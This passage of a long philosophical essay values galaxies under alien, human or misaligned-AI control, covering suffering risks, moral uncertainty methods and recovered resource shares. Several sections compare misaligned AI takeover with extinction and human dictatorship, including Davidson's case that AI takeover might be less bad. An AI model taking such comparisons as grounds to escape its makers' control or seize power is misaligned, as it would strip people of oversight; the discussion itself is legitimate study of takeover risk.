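His wording is ambiguous. If humans keep two thirds of the value and AI keeps one ninth, then *r* is 1/9 ÷ 2/3, or about 0.17. If he meant that humans keep only one third, *r* is about 0.33. He almost certainly didn't mean that AI would lose only one ninth, because AI control would then be better than human control, and he had just said that he likes AI values less.

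Even the lower reading is more than a hundred times the 0.001 from Soares's odds. This is partly because Greenblatt thinks the result can be good despite fairly large differences in values, whereas Soares thinks value is fragile. Greenblatt also expects more than half of intergalactic resources under human control to go to whatever people choose after careful, partly altruistic reflection. He thinks misaligned AI would be somewhat worse than no civilization from Earth, because aliens might use the space instead, but considerably better than nobody ever using it.

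His fractions leave out "acausal" trade, in which civilizations that can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts the other will do the same. He thinks such trade might supply half of the value of AI control. If it doubled that value and added nothing to the value of human control, the lower reading would rise from 0.17 to 0.33. But humans could presumably trade as well, so the increase would be smaller.

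Wei Dai, who has written extensively about decision theory and AI risk, asked why Greenblatt thought these values were positive at all. Dai's best guess, which he held very uncertainly, was that misaligned AI controlling the universe would have negative expected value. This is partly because he gives some weight to ethical views that focus on suffering, and because the worst possible experiences may be more bad than the best are good. He also worries about how the AI would affect the rest of reality. If there are vast numbers of other civilizations beyond our reach, most of the good or harm our civilization does might come from bargaining with them, threatening them, or manipulating vulnerable AI systems among them. An AI with bad values would compete with better civilizations for this influence.

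Greenblatt replied that he would be surprised if extortion took more than 5% of usable resources, and guessed that trade might add about 10% to the value of our universe, though he was wildly uncertain about both figures. No observation bears on either, so this part of the dispute is unlikely to be settled soon.

Greenblatt guessed that, for the same amount of computing, the worst experiences might be five times as bad as the best are good. If so, a misaligned AI that devoted a ninth of its resources to the best possible experiences and wasted nearly all the rest would cancel all the good by spending only about 2% on the worst experiences. A small positive estimate can therefore easily become negative. However, Greenblatt sees no strong reason to expect an AI to spend even that much on the worst experiences, and thinks that suffering which arises incidentally would be far less intense.

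### How the ratio falls below zero

A foreign civilization can be worse than empty space even if it doesn't want anyone to suffer. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes several ways this could happen. An advanced civilization might run huge numbers of simulations of evolution, in which most creatures would die in pain soon after birth. It might also run programs that learn from reward and punishment on an enormous scale because they are useful, even if they resemble the pain systems in our brains. Even a paperclip maximizer would need scientists, engineers and maintenance robots, which might suffer.

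In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz call such beings "tools" and expect that they could greatly outnumber the agents in charge. Factory farming is a familiar example. People developed it to get meat, and the suffering was a side effect. If nobody cares about the tools, the value of the civilization depends on how good or bad their lives are by default. Evolution may have made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure, but a designed mind need not share this imbalance, so even slight concern for the tools might be enough to make their lives good.

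Deliberate cruelty could do more damage per unit of resources than indifference, because a mind built to suffer would suffer more than a mind built to work. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think cruelty is much less likely. They compare future agents' preferences with our own reflective values and call them parallel if they agree, orthogonal if each side is neutral about what the other values, and anti-parallel if one side values exactly what the other hates. Agents could want so many different things that it would be a strange coincidence if they wanted the exact opposite of what we want.

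This is persuasive for an AI with random goals. It is less reassuring about social animals, which may evolve a taste for revenge or domination because it helps them control rivals. Humans have such tastes, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most human preferences about others are benevolent.

Conflict is a further danger, because a civilization might create suffering to carry out a threat, or simulate countless battles to plan a war. Soares expects little violence between mature civilizations, since each would have the best technology that physics allows and would gain more from trade than from a long war. This is a good reason to doubt that they would fight to the end, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would make threats or simulate wars.

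People who agree on how much happiness and suffering a galaxy contains may still disagree about whether it is better than nothing, because suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Someone who simply adds up welfare would probably call this future superb, since it has ten billion happy individuals for every unhappy one. But it would also have about a hundred trillion times as many unhappy individuals as there have ever been humans, and someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for such suffering would prefer an empty universe.

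*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that the risk of astronomical suffering is comparable to extinction risk in both severity and probability, and that many value systems, not only suffering-focused ones, share an interest in preventing it.

In the following invented example, a human galaxy contains 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and a foreign galaxy contains 10 of happiness and 2 of suffering. The judges differ only in how many units of happiness they think it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering.

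| Weight on suffering | Human galaxy | Foreign galaxy | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | −10 | −0.2 |
| 40 | −100 | −70 | 0.7 |

The foreign galaxy becomes worse than nothing at a weight of 5, and the human one at a weight of 20. In the last row, both are worse than nothing but the foreign one is less bad, so a judge who reaches these values should compare them directly and ignore the ratio.

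Soares's odds can also produce a negative ratio if the dystopias are bad enough. On the first scoring, the average value of alien control is negative if a typical Weak Dystopia is worse than −1.14, meaning that it does slightly more harm than the best future does good. On the second scoring, the threshold is −0.23. Soares seems to have milder dystopias in mind, since he considers it very unlikely that anyone would set out to make the future as bad as possible.

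### Whether humans would be kinder

Tomasik thinks there is about a 70% chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. He counts only suffering, so a future with more suffering could still contain far more happiness than misery. He doubts that humans would rescue wild animals on other planets, which is one way colonization might reduce suffering. He also points out that life on a planet's surface uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilization that captured the rest could run so many more minds that it would probably add more suffering than it removed.

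Tomasik then asks what follows if aliens would colonize the same region if we didn't. Suppose that compassionate humans would cause 0.5 units of suffering and aliens would cause 1. Human colonization would then be the lesser evil if the chance that aliens would otherwise come were above 50%. But compassionate humans may not stay in charge. If there is an even chance that a rogue AI or ruthless competition takes over and does as much harm as the aliens, the expected harm of colonization from Earth is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The chance that aliens would come then has to be above 75% for colonization from Earth to be the lesser evil, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident.

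He thinks humans might be kinder than average mainly because we seem much more empathetic than most animals on Earth, which may come from caring for our young and trading with strangers. He admits that any species capable of advanced technology might need some of the same traits. His other reason, which resembles Finnveden's, is that he expects people to agree more with their own society's morals than with those of a randomly chosen one.

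On the other hand, humans are likely to create minds like their own. An alien simulation might contain nothing we would recognise as pain, while a human one, run for science or entertainment, might contain a great deal of it. A kind civilization that fills space with minds capable of suffering could therefore cause more suffering than an uncaring one that fills it with machines that feel nothing.

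This complicates an argument by Brauner and Grosse-Holz. They infer that colonization by aliens would probably be worse than colonization by our descendants, since our reflective values are linked to human culture and brains. They imagine Ana, who is pessimistic about human colonization and should therefore be even more pessimistic about alien colonization. They also imagine Chris, who is optimistic about the human future and may think the alien one is either bad or just less good.

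Whether Ana should follow their advice depends on why she is pessimistic. If she fears that future humans won't care enough about others, aliens who share fewer of her values will probably care even less. But if she fears that humans will create too many minds like ours, some of which will suffer terribly, aliens may be safer. The same question arises for AI. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that, on nearly all moral views, colonization guided by human values would be better than colonization by an AI with arbitrary values.

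### When human control means one ruler

Human control could also mean that one person or a small group uses AI to seize power. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that this would be worse than a takeover by AI.

Davidson begins by comparing the average human with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely. He found the AI systems of the time more patient, honest and selfless than people, and expected future systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

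But neither average is the right comparison, because most people and perhaps most AI systems would never seize power. An AI that seized power would have escaped its makers' control, which suggests that their other efforts to shape its values may also have failed. Davidson thinks this is only a moderate reason to expect bad values, because training might give an AI good aims without making it accept human authority. A person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless and self-absorbed, and might also be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson adds that an AI capable of taking over would be less likely than a human ruler to mishandle threats, though a human ruler with AI advice could avoid the same mistakes.

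He sees a serious weakness in his own case. He expected later systems to do much of their training in automated environments that reward finished work, such as software that passes its tests. A system trained this way might care about making progress and using resources well, and fill galaxies with projects that mean nothing to us.

A LessWrong commenter on Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought he was right if AI is easy to align and wrong if it is hard, and expected training by results to make alignment harder. Others in the discussion thought that human takeover still looked better on average, even given his arguments.

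Another commenter argued that even a cruel dictator might do little harm to most of the universe, because few people have strong wishes about what happens in other galaxies and power-seekers usually want other people around to admire or fear them. Places the dictator could see might be terrible and places within easy reach of orders merely bad, but everywhere else might be quite good. Someone replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would have a reason to send probes to collect every distant star's energy, leaving nothing for anyone else. In that case, most of the ruler's galaxies would be worth about as much as empty ones.

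Davidson's comparison concerns takeovers, so it doesn't show that AI control is better than control by a free and varied humanity. But it does affect the value of human control against which AI control is measured. Suppose a galaxy is worth 1 under widely shared human control, 0.17 under a misaligned AI and 0.1 under a dictator. If human control has a 30% chance of ending in dictatorship, its average value is 0.73, and the value of misaligned AI control relative to human control rises from 0.17 to 0.23.

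## Combining the views under moral uncertainty

Few people are certain which view of foreign civilizations is right. Someone who finds the impartial view and a strongly human-centred one equally convincing may still have to decide what a foreign-controlled galaxy is worth. Averaging the two views' value ratios is one option, but while averaging usually works for uncertainty about facts, it can fail badly for uncertainty about values.

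### Uncertainty about facts and about values

Suppose a hedonist counts all pleasure equally. She thinks aliens would get either as much pleasure from a galaxy as humans would or a hundredth as much, with a 50% chance of each. She has one standard of value, and she could in principle settle the question by studying the aliens. Another person knows that the aliens would be exactly as happy as humans, but is unsure whether their happiness counts in full (*r* = 1) or a hundredth as much as ours (*r* = 0.01), which studying them wouldn't settle.

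Empirical and moral uncertainty can be hard to tell apart. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Sophie, who is sure that she ought not to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is missing a fact about what chickens experience or a moral truth about what makes something a person. They think it would be bizarre if she had to find out which it was before ordering dinner. They conclude that people should handle both kinds of uncertainty the same way, at least when the moral views measure value in comparable units.

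Someone who denies that there are moral facts can still be unsure which view she would adopt after learning and thinking more, rather than about which view is true, as Tomasik notes in Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. A 50% credence in the impartial view then means she thinks there is a 50% chance she would adopt it. If her conclusion could depend on which arguments she met first, her estimate has to take into account all the orders in which she might meet them. She might also find that she cares about both impartial welfare and humanity, and trades them off at a fixed rate. She would then hold a single view that values both, rather than being unsure which of two views to adopt.

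### Weighing views by probability and stakes

MacAskill and his co-authors argue for maximizing expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a given moral view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is right. You multiply each option's choiceworthiness on each view by your credence in that view, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. This is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, except that moral views replace possible states of the world.

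It makes sense to give moral claims probabilities even if moral truths, unlike tomorrow's weather, couldn't have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π couldn't have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

The case for counting stakes as well as probabilities rests partly on an example. Susan gives equal credence to the view that chimpanzee welfare matters a great deal and the view that it doesn't matter at all. Two of her three options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both views, so Susan is certain that it is wrong, but it still seems the sensible choice.

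### The same credences, two answers

Now take the judge who gives equal credence to *r* = 1 and *r* = 0.01. If he sets a human galaxy at 1 on both views, a foreign galaxy is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505.

He could equally well set a foreign galaxy at 1 on both views. A human galaxy is then worth 1 on the impartial view and 100 on the partial one, which averages

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5.

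A foreign galaxy is therefore worth about 0.02 human ones (1 ÷ 50.5). Both calculations use the same credences and correct arithmetic, but their answers differ about 25-fold and can lead to opposite choices. Offered one human galaxy or ten foreign ones, he should choose the foreign ones by the first calculation (5.05 against 1) and the human one by the second (50.5 against 10).

The choice of unit changes how much is at stake on each view. If the value of a human galaxy is fixed, the partial view differs from the impartial one only in assigning less value to foreign galaxies. If the value of a foreign galaxy is fixed, the partial view assigns a hundred times as much value to human galaxies as the impartial view does, and this large number dominates the average. Switching from the human unit to the foreign one has the same effect as keeping the human unit and raising his credence in the partial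 view from 50% to 99%. A unit halfway between, which multiplies the partial view's values by 10 instead of 100, gives *r* = 0.1. He could get any ratio between 0.01 and 1 by choosing the multiplier.

This is the two-envelopes problem for moral weights. In the original puzzle, one of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. Whichever you hold, the other seems equally likely to contain twice as much or half as much. That averages 1.25 times as much, so you seem to gain by swapping, and then by swapping back. The essay on Reducing Suffering gives a moral version in which you can spare either one human or two elephants from pain, and an elephant is equally likely to matter as much as a human or a quarter as much. On average, the two elephants together matter 1.25 times as much as the human if you measure in units of the human's value, but the human matters 1.25 times as much as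 the two elephants if you measure in units of theirs.

The hedonist avoids the problem because the facts determine which quantity is uncertain. If she knows how much pleasure a human galaxy would contain and is unsure only about the alien one, the ratio is 0.505. If she had instead measured the alien galaxy and was unsure whether a human one would contain the same amount or a hundred times as much, the ratio would be 0.02. Each calculation is right given what she knows. The second judge has no such measurement. He could multiply every value on one of his views by 1,000 without changing how that view ranks any options or gambles. For this reason, the essay advises against averaging moral weights at all.

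### What could justify a choice of unit

MacAskill and colleagues are less pessimistic, because some pairs of views differ on only one point. For example, one form of utilitarianism might count only humans, while another also counts animals at half the weight of humans. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals then has a value of 100 on the first view and 500 on the second. The two views seem to agree about the value of humans, so human welfare is the natural unit for comparing them.

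Other changes of view are harder to measure. In another example, Sophie thinks that her family's welfare matters more than that of strangers, and then comes to believe that everyone's matters equally. She might decide that family ties add no value, so her family matters only as much as strangers always did. Or she might decide that she is bound to everyone as she is to her family, so strangers matter as much as her family always did. She ranks options the same way in both cases, but everyone's welfare matters more on the second view. MacAskill and his co-authors suggest that disappointment would be a fitting response to the first discovery, and wonder to the second.

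The same test applies to galaxies, and the result depends on why someone favours humans. If he thinks that alien lives contain little of what makes a life good, he agrees with an impartial judge about human galaxies but not alien ones, which supports the human unit and a ratio of 0.505. If he thinks, in the spirit of Williams, that aliens are no less valuable than humans but that loyalty gives us extra reasons to favour our own, he agrees with the impartial judge about alien galaxies but adds value to human ones. That supports the foreign unit and a ratio of 0.02. Oddly, the more respectful attitude to aliens produces the lower ratio. But this assumes that loyalty multiplies value by a hundred, and none of Williams's arguments supports such a large factor.

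Another, more general argument for the human unit is that we know what pleasure and pain are from our own experience, and can understand alien welfare only as something more or less like our own. But aliens could make the same argument for their unit. Even if they agreed with the judge on every fact and probability, they would value one human galaxy as highly as 50.5 of their own, whereas he would value it as highly as about two of theirs.

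The foreign unit fails if foreign control has no value on the partial view. A human galaxy is then worth infinitely many foreign ones on that view, so even a tiny credence in it settles every comparison. The human unit has the same problem for anyone with some credence in a view on which human control is worthless. If *r* is negative, the foreign unit reverses the ranking.

Someone who denies moral facts could also base a unit on how strongly she would care under each view. People often compare moral outlooks by strength of feeling, as when they say that a friend used to find something mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. She could ask whether a future self who favoured humans would care more about human galaxies than an impartial future self would, or just less about alien ones. She may find this hard to predict, but it is a question about her own psychology.

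### Acting on the likeliest view

A simpler rule, which needs no units, is to act on whichever view one thinks most likely. It gives the judge no answer while his credences are equal. If he becomes even slightly more confident in one view, his ratio jumps to 1 or 0.01. The rule also ignores stakes, so Susan would have to choose an option with an even chance of being extremely wrong.

Its results also depend on whether people count versions of a view separately. If the judge had 60% credence in the impartial view and 40% in the partial one, the rule would give *r* = 1. He might then notice that his impartial view comes in a hedonist version and a desire-based version, each with 30%. The partial view is now the most likely, so *r* falls to 0.01, although he hasn't changed his mind about aliens.

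The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a version of the rule that treats two views as one only if the person is certain never to face a situation in which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of a rival view, which differ only in rare cases. Under this rule, Tracy would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions opposed it. She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, which solves the problem of how to count views but still ignores the stakes.

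### Equalising the spread of values

For views with no common unit, MacAskill and his co-authors propose variance normalisation, which they call "variance voting". It is meant to give each view an "equal say", apart from differences in credence. You rescale each view's values so that their standard deviation across the available options is the same for every view, then average the rescaled values, weighted by credence.

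An older proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart instead equalises the gap between the best and worst options. This gives too much influence to views that sort nearly everything into two classes, such as an absolute ban on lying. Someone might have 1% credence in that ban and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If each view's gap covers every possible option, she must treat a lie as being as bad on the absolutist view as that agony is on the utilitarian one. She therefore couldn't lie to a murderer to save her family. Equalising the standard deviations greatly reduces this distortion.

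In the galaxy case, the result depends on which options are available. Suppose the judge can leave everything empty, have one human galaxy, or have some number of foreign galaxies.

| Foreign galaxies in the third option | *r* after equalising the spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

In the middle row, the three options are worth 0, 1 and 10 on the impartial view, and 0, 1 and 0.1 on the partial view. The impartial values are spread exactly ten times as widely (the standard deviations are about 4.5 and 0.45), so equalising the spreads shrinks them tenfold relative to the partial values. One human galaxy then ties with ten foreign ones, which makes *r* 0.1. The top and bottom rows almost exactly reproduce the two original answers, although only the size of the foreign offer has changed.

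One could avoid this by measuring the spread over every conceivable option, but nobody knows how to survey them all. MacAskill and his co-authors therefore tentatively prefer to use only the available options. They also give each option a size, so that describing the same option in two ways doesn't count it twice. They intend the method only as a fair way to decide between views that can't be compared, so the ratios in the table don't measure what the galaxies are worth.

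### Bargaining among delegates

Another approach imagines a parliament in which each moral view has a delegate. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) credits the idea to Nick Bostrom and others. An earlier draft, by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, makes it precise with a standard model of bargaining from economics. The delegates choose the option that makes the following product as large as possible:

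(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …

Here *u* is the option's value on a delegate's view, *d* is the value on that view of what happens if the delegates can't agree, and *p* is the person's credence in the view. The delegates don't need a common unit, because multiplying all of one view's values by 1,000 multiplies every option's product by the same factor and doesn't change which option wins.

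If the judge has to choose between one human galaxy and ten foreign ones, and each delegate's fallback is the option she likes less, the delegates toss a coin. If they can divide the resources, each side gets half. With credences of 60% and 40%, they would divide them 60 to 40. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would usually give everything to one side in such cases, because each further unit of resources adds the same value as the last.

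Many people who are torn between two causes prefer to split their charity budget. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers the proposal that a donor should give 60% of her earnings to global health charities, in line with her credence. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which each delegate receives resources in proportion to the person's credence in the view that delegate represents, and the delegates then bargain over how to use them.

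### One galaxy in a billion

Delegates who care about different things can do better than an even compromise. Suppose they have a billion galaxies to allocate. One delegate represents a simple version of the fixed-bonus view and is fully satisfied if humanity survives with at least one galaxy. The other is impartial and thinks aliens would make twice as good use of every galaxy (*r* = 2). With equal credences, the best bargain gives humans one galaxy and aliens the other 999,999,999. The first delegate gets everything she wants, and the second loses only half a billionth of the value she could have had.

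A third delegate might think foreign control is worth a hundredth as much as human control, however many galaxies are involved. In this example, the survival view has 40% credence and the other two views have 30% each. If the fallback for each of the other two delegates is the division she likes least, they split the territory equally. Although the survival view has the most credence, its delegate has no use for more galaxies once humanity is safe.

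Expected choiceworthiness would also reserve one galaxy for humanity in both cases, unless the chosen unit made humanity's survival worth almost nothing. But with three views, it would give all the other 999,999,999 galaxies to one side. Aliens would get them if a human galaxy is the unit for the two views on which scale matters, and humans would get them if the unit is a foreign galaxy. Bargaining avoids this result, but the delegates need to know what happens if they fail to agree.

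Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several fallbacks and find none uniquely compelling. The choice of fallback can matter as much as the choice of unit. The table below shows the bargain between two delegates with equal credence, one with *r* = 2 and the other with *r* = 0.01.

| Fallback if the delegates disagree | Share of galaxies for humans |
|---|---|
| Each delegate gets the division she likes least | 50% |
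| A coin toss decides which delegate gets her favourite outcome | 50% |
| Every galaxy stays empty | 99.5% |
| Aliens take everything | 0% |

If the galaxies would otherwise stay empty, the impartial delegate gains a lot even when humans take everything, while the partial delegate gains very little unless humans get the galaxies. The product of their gains is therefore largest when humans get nearly all the galaxies. If aliens would otherwise take everything, any change makes the impartial delegate worse off, so she refuses every proposal.

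The result also depends on how many decisions the delegates settle at once. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is torn between a utilitarian view, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense view, on which the decision about killing matters far more. If the delegates settle each decision separately, they toss a coin each time, and the average result scores 0 on both views, on a scale from −10 to 10. If they settle the decisions together, each delegate concedes the one that matters less on its view. Jenny then lets the two die and donates to preventing extinction, which scores 9 on both views. Ideally the delegates would bargain over all her decisions at once, but nobody can do that in practice.

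If value on each view grows in proportion to territory, bargaining also treats a coin toss for the whole territory as being as good as an even division. People who like to split their donations would rarely accept a coin toss for the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

### Small credences in views with huge stakes

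The strongest objection to that conclusion is that, under expected choiceworthiness, a very unlikely view can determine the result. Suppose someone has 99% credence in *r* = 0.01 and 1% in a view on which aliens have such rich lives that *r* = 1,000. If a human galaxy is the unit, a foreign galaxy is worth about 10, almost all of it from the 1% view. If a foreign galaxy is the unit instead, a human galaxy is worth about 99, so *r* is about 0.01 and the unlikely view has almost no effect.

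In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't feel anything. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so even a very small credence in their suffering leads her to devote nearly all her time and money to them. The same thing happens in space when views respond differently to scale. Suppose humanity's survival is worth as much as 1,000 galaxies on the fixed-bonus view, and a billion galaxies are at stake. With a human galaxy as the unit, 99% credence in that bonus counts for 990 galaxies, while 1% credence in a view on which every galaxy matters counts for 10 million. The two views rarely conflict, because humanity can survive on so few resources, but if they did, the view with 1% credence would determine the choice.

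MacAskill and his co-authors report that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are inclined to accept such results in a similar dispute, between utilitarians who add up welfare and those who average it. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argues that any rule that avoids such domination has an uncomfortable consequence, because it must sometimes reject a slightly lower chance of a larger prize, however large that prize is.

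Bargaining is more resistant to domination. Suppose that value on each view is proportional to territory, and that failing to reach a deal would be as bad for each delegate as the division she likes least. A delegate with 1% of the credence then gets 1% of the galaxies, however much she thinks is at stake. But if having no deal were disastrous on the 99% view and only slightly bad on the 1% view, the 99% delegate would need a deal much more, and the 1% delegate could get nearly all the galaxies.

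## What each view recommends about extinction, AI takeover and sharing space

Someone who has settled on a value ratio, whether by conviction, averaging or bargaining, also needs the recovered share, *s*, to work out how much value would be lost if humans went extinct. This is the fraction of the galaxies humans would have settled that other civilizations would use instead.

### The loss from human extinction

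Let everything that humans would do with their part of the universe be worth 1. If humans die out, other civilizations use a fraction *s* of the same resources, and each unit is worth *r*. The loss is therefore

loss = 1 − *s* × *r*.

| *r* for aliens | Loss if *s* = 0.84 | Loss if *s* = 0.64 | Loss if *s* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 1/3 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.997 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
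| −1 | 1.84 | 1.64 | 1.01 |

If what aliens do has no value, how much they take doesn't matter, and if it has negative value, their arrival adds to the loss. The loss becomes a gain if *r* is above 1 ÷ *s*, which is about 1.19 when *s* is 0.84. Baum's argument for making way for happier aliens works only if *r* is at least that high.

The formula covers only the resources that humans might use. It leaves out the deaths of the people who would die, which are a further loss on all four views. It also multiplies two averages, which is accurate only if *s* and *r* are uncorrelated. If ruthless expansion mostly succeeds in crowded universes, aliens will be worth least where they would recover the most resources, and the true loss will be larger than the table shows.

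### Where the recovered share comes from

*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025) examines the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, that other civilizations would eventually take most of humanity's resources if humans never expanded. Riché's best guess is that they would take 84% or more, or 64% on conservative assumptions.

Riché took both figures from earlier models. The 64% comes from Lukas Finnveden's 2019 calculation, in which humanity gets about 5% of the region it could reach, and 36% of that share would go unused without us. The 84% comes from Tristan Cook's 2022 simulations of when civilizations appear and how they spread. Riché got this number by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs, so the second digit means little.

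Both are averages over the universes we might be living in, some crowded and some nearly empty, and they depend heavily on the weight given to each. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. In the first, civilizations are so rare that humans could have their whole region, and nobody would take any of it if humans died out. In the second, civilizations are a thousand times as common, so humans would get only a fifth of their region, and neighbours would take 90% of that fifth if humans died out.

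A person who reasons causally counts only what her choice brings about. Five times as much territory depends on her choice in the empty universe as in the crowded one, so she gives the empty universe a weight of 1 and the crowded one a weight of 0.2. Her average recovered share is 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 0.15.

But the universe may be so large that it contains exact copies of her, on planets just like Earth, who face the same choice. She can't affect them, but they think exactly as she does, so whatever she chooses, they choose too. Evidential decision theory tells her to take account of everything her choice is evidence for, including what her copies do. Her decision then concerns all of their territory as well as her own. The crowded universe has a thousand times as many copies, so its weight rises from 0.2 to 200, and the recovered share rises to 0.9 × 200 ÷ 201, or about 0.90. (The weight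 doesn't keep growing as universes get more crowded. An exact copy also has to see a sky without aliens, and in a very crowded universe few people would.)

Riché therefore finds the hypothesis mostly false under purely causal reasoning. Without the copies, the recovered share is probably below 1% on Finnveden's figures and below 50% on Cook's.

A causal reasoner can still reach the high figures if she treats her own existence as evidence that the universe contains many people in her position, as Finnveden's calculation does. Philosophers dispute that inference too. Riché suggests that someone unsure between the two decision theories should mostly follow the evidential one, because much more is at stake if that theory is right, though he admits that this isn't fully rigorous. The same kind of reasoning can also lead someone to follow a view she gives 1% credence over one she gives 99%.

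### Doubts about the neighbours

Nobody has observed an expanding civilization. Tyler John told Riché that the hypothesis seems plausible, but only if there are other agents in the part of the universe we can affect. MacAskill wrote in 2023 that one could reasonably put a 90% chance on another technological species evolving on Earth after us, and a 90% chance on aliens settling the star systems we would have settled. If those chances are independent, there is a 99% chance that someone else would use the resources. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that he thinks it more likely that we are alone.

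The models behind Riché's figures allow for uncertainty about how common civilizations are, but they assume that those that reach space expand as fast as they can. Perhaps most never expand. If there is a 50% chance that humans would expand and nobody else would, *s* falls from 0.84 to 0.42, and the loss at *r* = 1 rises from 0.16 to 0.58. If travel between galaxies is impossible for everyone, nobody would recover anything, but humans would have had nothing beyond our galaxy to lose.

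Two smaller corrections have opposite effects. Riché guesses that about 6% of the resources would be wasted as stars burned out before another civilization arrived, which lowers 84% to 79%. But Earth should stay habitable for another one or two billion years, so a second intelligent species might evolve here and recover some of the loss. How likely that is depends on what killed the first one. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return this century at between 1% and 5%, meaning an event that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no technological species ever evolves here again. Mogensen, who doubts that evolution would produce another technological culture, suspected that an engineered pandemic might be the key scenario.

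### Preventing extinction or improving what survives

If human extinction would lose little value, that changes which projects look best. Suppose one project reduces extinction risk by one percentage point, and another makes the future 1% better if humans survive. At *s* = 0.84 and *r* = 1, the first is worth 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016 and the second about 0.01, roughly six times as much. At *r* = 1/3, the first is worth 0.0072, which is close to the value of the second. When Riché raised this in the symposium, MacAskill replied that the effect would reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agreed.

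*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues on other grounds that improving the future can matter more than preventing extinction. In one of its examples, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would entrench authoritarian control and make civilization permanently 5% less valuable.

With the government, the future is worth 0.95. Without it, there is a 99% chance of a future worth 1 and a 1% chance of one worth *s* × *r*. The expected value without the government is 0.99 if the galaxies would otherwise stay empty, and 0.998 if equally good aliens would recover 84% of them. Aliens therefore slightly strengthen the case against the government, unless they would do more harm than good. At *s* = 0.84, the government comes out ahead only if aliens would do nearly five times as much harm with a galaxy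 as humans would do good.

This calculation also concerns only the long run. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone whose loyalty is mainly to people alive today, like Barnett, could reasonably think preventing those deaths matters more than a 5% improvement in the distant future.

### Comparing takeover with extinction

A misaligned AI that seized power could settle all the space that humans would have settled. If *a* is the value ratio for that AI, the resources are worth *a* after a takeover and *s* × *r* after an extinction that leaves no AI behind. For distant resources, then, takeover is worse than extinction when

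*a* < *s* × *r*.

The following comparison uses 1/9 for the AI, in line with one of Greenblatt's guesses, and an illustrative 1/3 for aliens.

| Recovered share | Value left after extinction | Value left after takeover | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 | Extinction |
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Takeover |
| 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.11 | Takeover |

In a forum debate with Barnett, one participant valued alien control at 50% to 90% of human control, and control by AI systems that take over at 10% to 30%. At *s* = 0.84, extinction would leave a value between 0.42 and 0.76, which is more than the 0.3 that the best of those AI systems would produce. Barnett's own arguments support the opposite ranking. An impartial judge who thinks AI systems, aliens and humans would all do equally well would value a takeover at 1 and extinction at 0.84, because the AI would use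 everything.

Greenblatt ranked these outcomes in March 2025, when Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, invited forum users to debate whether preventing extinction is more important than improving the futures in which we survive. He considered a human extinction that spared other primates better than the destruction of all life on Earth, because the surviving primates would probably produce another civilization within 10 to 100 million years. He ranked misaligned AI takeover just below both. To explain this, he sketched a case in which aliens had about an even chance of colonizing most of our region. The third row of the table gives the same order.

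He later removed the ranking from his comment because it was easy to misread out of context. The comment hadn't explained the difference between preferring one outcome to another and deciding how to act, which may also depend on duties not to harm people. The ranking also has limited relevance to policy. In the table, human control is worth 1 and each alternative is worth less than half as much, so the obvious aim is to avoid both alternatives.

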